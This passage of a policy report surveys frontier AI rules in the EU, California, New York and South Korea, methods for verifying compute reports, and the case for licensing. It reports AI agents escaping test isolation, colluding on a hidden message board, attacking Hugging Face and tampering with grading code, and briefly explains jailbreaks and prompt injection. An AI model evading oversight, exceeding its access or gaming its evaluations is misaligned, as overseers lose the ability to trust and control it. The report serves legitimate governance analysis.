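| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
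| Level of oversight | Reporting, with a power to remove models | Reporting | Registration | Reporting |

### The European Union's notification duty

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is headquartered. If the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under the Commission's text of *Article 52*, that period starts when the model crosses the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. This prevents a developer from timing its decision to avoid giving advance warning, which the American draft rule of 2024 allowed. A developer that decided on April 16 to start a run on May 1 would have to notify the Commission by April 30.

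The notice must include the information showing that the model meets the test. The provider can also argue in the notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. If its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them, and the model remains subject to the extra duties.

The European Commission can also designate a model without a notice, if it discovers the model itself or is alerted by the 60 independent experts on its AI Scientific Panel. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for new reasons that have arisen since. Article 52 doesn't mention reconsideration for models that crossed the compute threshold and failed to rebut the presumption.

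The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The EU duty is a reporting duty rather than a registration duty, because the Commission compiles the list itself and a provider doesn't need to be on it to operate lawfully.

The consolidated text of *Article 51* still set the threshold at 10^25 on July 27, 2026, so the Commission had not yet used its power to change it. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and later. While lawmakers were negotiating the package, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

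Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice that spells out these duties, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

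For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to companies about compliance. It still prefers to start that way, but since August 2, 2026 it has had formal powers to use when that is not enough. It can demand documents and information under *Article 91* if it states its purpose and a deadline, and it can test a provider's model. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, covers how a provider must give access and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

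Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A recall request does not require such an evaluation and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

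*Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request, infringes the Act, gives misleading information, or refuses access to a model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

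This goes further than a reporting duty and resembles the FDA's power to suspend a food factory. But a developer can release a model in Europe without prior approval, and officials who want it withdrawn have to build a case while people are using it.

### The first European requests, and the dispute over testing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Epoch AI had placed only a dozen developers above 10^25 a year earlier. The requests reached many more companies because the Act also sets documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models below that threshold.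 Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

The requests came weeks after two serious incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. It is unclear how well the EU's reporting channel worked. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post.

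The Commission has since put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to press reports summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

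*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It had not yet opened the proceedings required before a fine.

The companies' best defense may be that the Act exempts research. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers testing, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's guidelines support that view because they date a model's lifecycle from the start of the main training run. The Commission's position would be strongest for a model that later reached the EU market, since the provider would then have had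 to assess the model's risks. For a model that never left the company, the exemption looks hard to overcome, and a dangerous experiment might fall outside the Act.

Staffing is another constraint. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is little more than one safety employee for each company that received a request in August. Lawfare noted that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

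### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The threshold is 10^26 operations, and the statute counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The Commerce Department's draft rule had not settled whether that later training counted.

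Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which BillTrack50 describes as those with annual revenues over $500 million. A well-funded start-up with little revenue is therefore exempt from them.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish a safety framework and update it every year (ZwillGen, *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation*, 2025). The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

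No official approves the framework, and the state sets no minimum level of safety. But a company that breaks its own published rules violates the law. This makes its public promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Summaries are due every three months by default, but the company can choose another reasonable schedule. Officials can learn from them about risks from a model the public has never seen, although a weakness is that the company writes both the assessment and the summary.

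Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

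The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard this standard is to meet. It injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify as deception to meet it. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke out of their environment without deceiving anyone, or that the break-in didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe. The state could reply that the agents' ability to attack an outside company showed that risk. A statute meant to give early warning would work better if it clearly covered an AI system breaking into another company's computers.

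Officials who receive a report can share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it is exempt from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 does not let them stop a training run or a release. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. In Europe, a company with $20 billion of revenue could face a penalty of up to about $600 million for a single violation.

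The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary of incidents until 2027. Until then, outsiders can read the companies' frameworks but can't tell how many incidents the companies have reported.

### New York's RAISE Act and its disclosure statement

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

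Much of the amended RAISE Act copies California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its rules on frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main differences are a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Since most large developers operate in both states, 72 hours will probably become the effective deadline for incidents that both laws cover.

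The other big difference is the disclosure statement, which a large frontier developer must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement contains the company's identity and contact details, and information about its owners if it is privately or closely held (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). The company must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

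This duty amounts to registration, though the law calls it disclosure. The company must identify itself to an official before it can operate lawfully, and must keep its entry current. The American register of food factories works similarly, and also requires renewal every two years. Neither Cybersecurity Law Report nor MultiState describes a step at which the office approves or refuses a statement, so this is not a license. The filing also contains nothing about a particular model, and a developer that has filed can train its next one without asking permission.

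The office can write further rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements" for safety and transparency, and could use this power to demand more information, such as notice of planned training runs. A rule that made developers wait for approval would be much harder to justify, because that is neither reporting nor publication. The Department of Financial Services licenses banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms, so it has the experience to run a licensing system if the legislature created one.

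The new office and the attorney general share enforcement against large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing it. The law isn't in effect yet, so there are no filings or penalties to judge it by.

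### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on January 22, 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*), more than five months after the EU's duties began to apply. Officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier AI the first in the world (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), but that is true only among individual countries.

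The decree designates systems trained with at least 10^26 operations as "high-performance AI", according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), which describes the government's notice of the draft. The threshold is for cumulative training compute. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives it as operations *per second*, but no computer is that fast, and the figure would be a million times the speed at which Biden's order made a computing cluster reportable.

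Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act specifies little about what the report should contain. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, ministry notices specify what to document and when to file, and non-binding guidelines provide checklists and forms. The ministry can therefore update the details easily, but it can also weaken the duty without returning to the legislature.

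The Act sets separate duties for "high-impact" AI. That category depends on how people use a system, for example to decide who gets a public service, so a small model can fall into it. A frontier model used for such a purpose has to meet both sets of duties.

If the ministry suspects a violation, it can investigate and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), though the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, civil society groups called the draft rules "virtually non-existent" in 2025, while industry said they would hurt competitiveness. The civil society groups have a point about the fines, which are trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The order could matter more to a company that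 wants to keep doing business in Korea.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage state AI laws that conflict with his preference for light regulation. Under the order, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department has 90 days to list them. Commerce must also withhold broadband grants from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission is asked to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules, and White House advisers must work with Congress on a law that would override conflicting state AI laws more broadly.

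The order cannot repeal a state statute. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after it. The order cites a Colorado law as its example of an onerous one, not SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

A lawsuit could argue that the state laws burden interstate commerce, but Morrison Foerster is unsure how far that argument would succeed without new federal rules. The order also singles out laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A First Amendment argument is strongest against the published safety frameworks, because they require a company to explain its views on catastrophic risk in public. It is weak against New York's disclosure statement, which consists of names, contact details and owners.

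Withholding grants is also legally doubtful because the Supreme Court requires conditions on federal money to relate to the purpose of the grant, and a law on frontier AI safety has little to do with building broadband networks.

A national reporting standard could fit with the state laws more easily. New York's office can accept federal rules as an alternative way to report incidents, as Davis Polk notes, and SB 53 has a similar provision. A company could then file one incident report under federal rules, but would still have to publish its framework and, in New York, file its disclosure statement.

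Only Congress could clearly override all of these duties. In 2025 the Senate soundly rejected proposals for a moratorium on state AI laws. According to Uuk, Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers. Their win makes an override on the president's terms less likely. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, California's duties remain in force, and New York's begin on January 1, days before the new Congress meets.

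## How a regulator can check what developers report

Without a way to check reports, regulators must rely on developers to report accurately. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training plans and test results but gave officials no method for verifying them. California and New York also rely mostly on companies' own accounts. A developer could deliberately mislead officials in four main ways.

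| What the developer does | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a run | Trains a model for internal use and files nothing | Cloud bills, chip sales, electricity use or an employee |
| Splits a run | Trains halfway with one cloud company and finishes with another | Usage records from both companies, added together |
| Undercounts a run | Assumes a lower utilization than the chips achieved | Measurements from the chips |
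| Describes tests selectively | Reports an average score and leaves out the worst answers | Raw results, or an outside tester who repeats the test |

A developer can undercount its training compute without telling an obvious lie. If 100,000 H100s train a model for 30 days at 45% utilization, they perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A developer that assumed 30% utilization would report 7.8 × 10^25 and conclude that it was below the 10^26 threshold.

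### What a cloud operator can see

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud company, so officials can ask that company about them too. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what these companies know about their customers, partly through six interviews with cloud operators. Billing records are the most reliable source, because they show the number and type of chips and the hours of use, and a customer can hardly falsify them. Operators often also record electricity use and the traffic between machines for maintenance. They don't normally look at a customer's code or data.

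Suppose an operator's records show that a customer rented 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At 10^15 operations per second each, the chips could have performed at most 4.7 × 10^26 operations with 16-bit arithmetic. Heim and colleagues use this cluster, at 34% utilization, as an example of what it takes to reach 10^26 operations, but it would reach that total in 57 days and perform 1.6 × 10^26 in 90. An operator that had not measured utilization could assume a range of 30% to 50%, which would put the total between 1.4 × 10^26 and 2.3 × 10^26. If the customer had used 8-bit arithmetic, the total could be twice as high.

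These figures put an upper limit on the customer's total computing use but don't identify individual runs. The 2024 draft rule would have covered one training run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations but not two runs of 0.8 × 10^26, and both could produce the same bill. So could 90 days of answering users' questions with a finished model. The upper limit is most useful for ruling customers out. A customer with 5,000 H100s for 90 days could not have passed 10^26 operations on them, even with 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, so nobody needs to investigate further.

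An operator can ask what the chips are for, but Egan and Heim (2023) acknowledge in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the answer is hard to verify. Maintenance data can help. In a frontier training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, has to exchange data with its users. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a program on data from more than 3,000 AI jobs on an MIT computing cluster. The program could tell ten types of model apart with 95% accuracy. Other researchers classified other kinds of heavy computing with similar accuracy, in some cases from electricity use alone.

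Even at that accuracy, most flags would be false if frontier training runs were rare. Suppose operators ran 1,000 large jobs in a year and ten were frontier training runs. With a 5% error rate, the program would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six flags would be false. Commercial clusters are also more varied than the ones in the experiments, and a customer might try to disguise its work. Disguise usually makes training less efficient, though. The 60,000-chip cluster would cost about $260 million to rent for 90 days, so a 10% loss of efficiency would waste $26 million. A flag justifies asking the customer questions, but not accusing it of breaking the law.

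Billing records and network traffic can't show what data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that could let a developer prove such facts to a regulator without revealing its code. When Heim and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had fully validated the technique in commercial use.

### Split runs and private data centers

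American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers divided their money among accounts or days to avoid the reports, and Congress made this a crime. A developer could similarly split a training run between two cloud companies by training a model partway with one, copying the weights to the other, and continuing there.

Heim and colleagues think it would be difficult to hide a training run by splitting it among operators, because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. To keep a run of 10^27 operations under a 10^26 threshold, a developer would need more than ten operators, and few companies have clusters of the right size. The argument is much weaker just above the threshold, since a run of 1.5 × 10^26 could be split between two operators. Operators could catch such a run by looking at how fast a customer is computing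 as well as at its total. They could also compare records, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. It would be simpler for each operator to send its totals to an official who adds them up.

The more serious gap is that some of the largest developers own their data centers. Google and Meta would be reporting on themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties to the companies that supply their compute. Heim and colleagues point out that both partners in such an arrangement gain from fast progress and have a reason to collude on false reports. To check these companies' reports, officials need evidence from outside the data center or permission to enter it.

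### Chip sales, electricity and satellite images

A registry of chip sales, part of what the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2024, would measure capacity, not use. Officials could learn from it that a company owned 100,000 H100s, which can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year at 40% utilization, enough for a dozen training runs at the threshold, but not whether the company had done any such runs. Smuggling and unrecorded resale would make the count too low. The registry would also miss chips that a company designs for itself, as Google does, unless it covered manufacturing as well as sales.

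Electricity use is harder to hide. The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for a few hundred H100s, to report their energy use. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so a site that draws 140 megawatts could hold about 100,000 of them. But newer chips perform more operations per watt, and a chip's power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work it does. An official who didn't know the type of chip could easily misjudge the amount of computation by a factor of two. Annual totals also combine training with the data center's other work.

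Satellite images are useful when no one has reported a site. They show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, from which an analyst can estimate the maximum electricity supply and then the number of chips. Each step adds error, and the images can't show what the chips are doing, so they are stronger evidence of a large data center than of its owner crossing a compute threshold.

### Inspectors, testers and employees

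An inspector inside the data center can count the chips and compare them with the registry. The inspector can also read the activity counters and logs, which give a much better estimate of training compute than a power bill does. But an inspector can learn little about a run that ended a month earlier if the company has deleted its logs. A regulator would therefore need both the right to enter and a rule on how long companies must keep logs.

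None of these sources shows whether a model is dangerous. To find out, officials need testers, either their own or outside ones, with enough access to test the model thoroughly. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester who tries 100 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing one, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. The tester also has to confirm that the developer has supplied the same model it uses or sells, with the same tools. Even then, the test can miss dangerous answers if the tester asks the wrong questions.

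Employees can know things that no instrument records, such as a manager's decision to report one training run as two or to omit a bad result. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a data-center engineer who noticed an unreported run would have to rely on more general whistleblower law.

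In banking, Congress increased the financial rewards for successful tips about money laundering in 2022. Under SB 53, a reward set as a share of the fine would give employees little incentive to report, because the maximum fine is $1 million and an employee may own stock worth more than that. A tip gives officials a reason to look at the logs or repeat a test, though it isn't proof.

### The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers

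In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule to collect information from cloud companies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute on foreign threats. The rule would require cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report those whose transactions could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). A report would contain the customer's identity and information about the training run, according to JD Supra.

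The proposal would have required a company to report only what it knew about, which gave it a reason not to look closely. The definition of a reportable model was also unfinished, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that it could cover every sufficiently large model, since the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical details later. Because the proposal covered only foreigners, regulators could not have used it to check the reports that American developers were sending under the Defense Production Act.

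Egan and Heim had recommended a narrower scheme that would apply only to customers, from any country, using enough compute to train a frontier model. The operator would verify the company, its directors and its real owners, ask what the compute was for, and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. This scheme would involve a handful of customers and the richest cloud companies, while the Commerce proposal would also have reached ordinary web hosts. The i2Coalition, a trade group, noted in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members were small or medium-sized businesses.

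AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which called for the reports on training runs, but the identity checks came from an earlier order, Order 13984 of January 2021. A later presidential notice continuing the national emergency over malicious cyber activity lists both orders but marks only Order 14110 as revoked, so a president could probably revive the identity checks without a new order.

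Banking history suggests that even a final rule would need active enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States has since made foreign cloud operators responsible for controlling who uses advanced chips. A Chinese company already needed a license to obtain such chips, but it could rent them in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

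The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If the data center begins to serve such a customer after the sale, its owner or operator must get the license. Operators that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or face future export restrictions. The bureau decides applications case by case.

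The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the limit. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 needed to train DeepSeek-V3. The rule therefore applies to much smaller clusters than Biden's order did. It also covers running models as well as training them.

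BIS has little power to make a Chinese developer file an honest report, but much more over a Malaysian data center that wants to keep buying American chips. It therefore requires the data center's operator to investigate its customers and their owners. The operator can also cut off a customer immediately, whereas nobody can recall a chip after shipping it.

The method has the same weaknesses as other checks on cloud customers. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online store. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is doing, which is the hardest thing for it to verify. BIS adds up computing power across data centers that work together as one system, but a customer might be able to rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. The restrictions concern overseas data centers, so they don't require the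 identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024 for American ones.

Tracing a company's ultimate parent may have become harder too. Egan and Heim pointed to a US Treasury rule that would make companies disclose their real owners from January 2024. The Treasury permanently ended that reporting in August 2026 and will delete the data it collected, according to Encompass, which sells identity-checking software.

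### Trade secrets, privacy and a file worth stealing

Compliance costs depend mainly on how many customers a rule covers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022. Checking a few dozen frontier customers would cost a tiny fraction of that, while checking the identity behind every foreign cloud account would be closer to what banks do.

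The harm to trade secrets could be larger. A competitor that knows the size and timing of a training run can work out when to expect the next model, and some cloud companies, such as Google, compete with the AI developers that buy their computing power. Foreign customers may also worry about the American government. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 it used surveillance powers to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. If customers move to countries with fewer checks, American officials will see less than before.

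Heim and colleagues suggest that operators could keep detailed records themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects customers, but no official would have the totals needed to detect a run split between operators. As a compromise, each operator could report only the name and total compute of any customer that uses more than 10^25 operations. A developer could then hide a run of 10^26 only by dividing it among more than ten operators. Officials could demand the detailed records if the totals didn't match the developer's report.

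If the government collected less information from developers, a theft of its files would do less damage. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) describes American data centers as especially attractive to foreign adversaries because they hold sensitive data and controlled chips and depend on control systems that an intruder could manipulate. A spy who stole a complete government file would learn which building holds the most valuable model weights, how the owner protects them and when the next training run will finish. An official doesn't need those details in advance to check a compute total.

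## Why a regulator might license developers, and how a license would work

Accurate reports can still reach a regulator too late to prevent harm. Under a licensing requirement, a developer could not legally do the work until it had satisfied an official. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early case for licensing, two months after Altman's Senate testimony. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Sara Hooker, who argued against compute thresholds a year later, though the paper notes that not every author endorsed every claim.

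The paper puts safety standards and reporting first. It reserves licensing for the highest-risk work, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. It warns that licensing 2023 models could be excessive.

### The case made in 2023

The argument for licensing starts from the claim that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular abilities can improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Other researchers dispute how sudden these changes are, since a strict scoring rule can make gradual progress look abrupt. Even without sudden jumps, abilities and faults can go unnoticed until users find them. Users discovered that models solve more problems when told to reason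 step by step, and years after GPT-3's release, one user found a meaningless string of characters that made it malfunction.

If the developer can't predict what a model will do, an official who reads the training plan can't either, and a refusal would be guesswork. Unpredictability is therefore a better reason to attach conditions to a training run than to require permission before it starts. The developer might have to stop partway and test a saved copy, or stay within some multiple of the compute used for the largest model that officials already consider safe. The case for requiring permission before internal use or release is stronger, because by then there is a model to test. But some abilities emerge only once many people use a model, so officials would also need the power to withdraw an approval.

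Even when developers know what a model can do, they find it hard to make a release safe. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email that tells an assistant to send out its owner's private data. The harm often depends on context the developer can't see, since the same persuasive paragraph could go into a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

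This supports requiring permission before release, when outsiders gain access to the model. But no official can certify that a safeguard is unbreakable, so a simple yes or no would be hard to justify. Anderljung and colleagues propose graded outcomes. A developer could release a model freely if tests made severe risks look very unlikely. If the tests left real doubt, the developer would keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for new dangers for a period such as 12 months. If a model had both dangerous and valuable uses, the developer could offer it to customers whose identity it had checked and block some uses. If the developer couldn't reduce a severe risk, it would not release the model and would consider deleting it.

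The final claim is that models spread. Running a copy of a model costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse a model than could build one. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and people posted them on public websites within a week. Even when a company kept its model on its own servers, competitors commonly matched or beat its results within one or two years.

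Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, which is a strong reason to require permission before publication. It is also the best argument for a check before training, because a thief can take the weights before release. An official can judge a company's security without predicting what the model will do, but good security does not show whether the model is worth building.

Spread also limits what a license can achieve. If a competitor outside the law's reach can match a model within two years, refusing to license that model delays its dangers by two years at most. That could be long enough to fix software flaws or prepare a vaccine. Anderljung and colleagues accept that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, governments should put more effort into defending against dangerous uses than into stopping them. Training costs are falling, perhaps about sixfold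 a year for a given ability, which brings that situation closer.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the unreleased models

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack, and had meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had been using an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 helped to break into Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office promoting a bill discussed below.

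The agents' cooperation was a surprise, which supports the claim that dangerous behavior can appear without warning. Their hacking skill can't have been much of a surprise, since OpenAI was testing for it. A license that applied only at release would not have covered the test. Requiring permission before internal use might have helped if the requirement extended to testing and officials checked the isolation themselves. A written description of the isolation would have looked fine. To find the fault, an inspector would have had to try passing a message from one agent to another, and someone would have had to read the logs daily.

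The incident also raises a problem for any license that depends on test scores. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, on July 19 five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Officials can't rely on a score if the model can reach the system that produces it, so they would need to run the important tests on computers that neither the model nor the developer controls.

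Ordinary law can respond to such an incident too. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit is a reasonable response to a break-in that injured nobody, but it would be a poor response to an accident that killed thousands. Anderljung and colleagues want licensing for such cases because penalties come only after the harm.

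Axios reported on November 24 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

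The companies are holding models back without a release license, which may suggest that one isn't needed, but they can change their minds, and the models already exist. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. A strict license at release could encourage such internal use, because a company that couldn't sell a model could still use it to build the next one.

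Axios's report of what employees believe is weaker evidence than a test result, but together with the break-in it makes a fairly good case for moving the main decision from public release to internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose an internal model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and who is responsible for it. A licensing authority could ask for the same information and withhold permission until it was satisfied.

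### The stages of a license

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests building up to a full license gradually. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about expected abilities, security and planned tests. Eventually they might need approval for particular runs, as researchers do for some high-risk biological experiments. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring approval for training a model, releasing its weights, and offering access to it through the company's servers.

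The table combines these proposals with common practice in other licensed trades.

| Stage | What the developer provides | What the authority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Owners, finances, sites and planned runs | Whether the file is complete |
| Fitness | Managers' records and past incidents | Whether these people should run such a company |
| Security | Entry to its buildings and systems | Whether a thief could take the weights |
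| Safety case | Evidence that a planned run is acceptably safe | Whether training may start, and where it must pause |
| Test results | Raw results and access for outside testers | Whether staff, and later the public, may use the model |
| Conditions | Logs, incident reports and repeat tests | Whether to tighten or relax the conditions |
| Renewal | An updated file | Whether the license continues |
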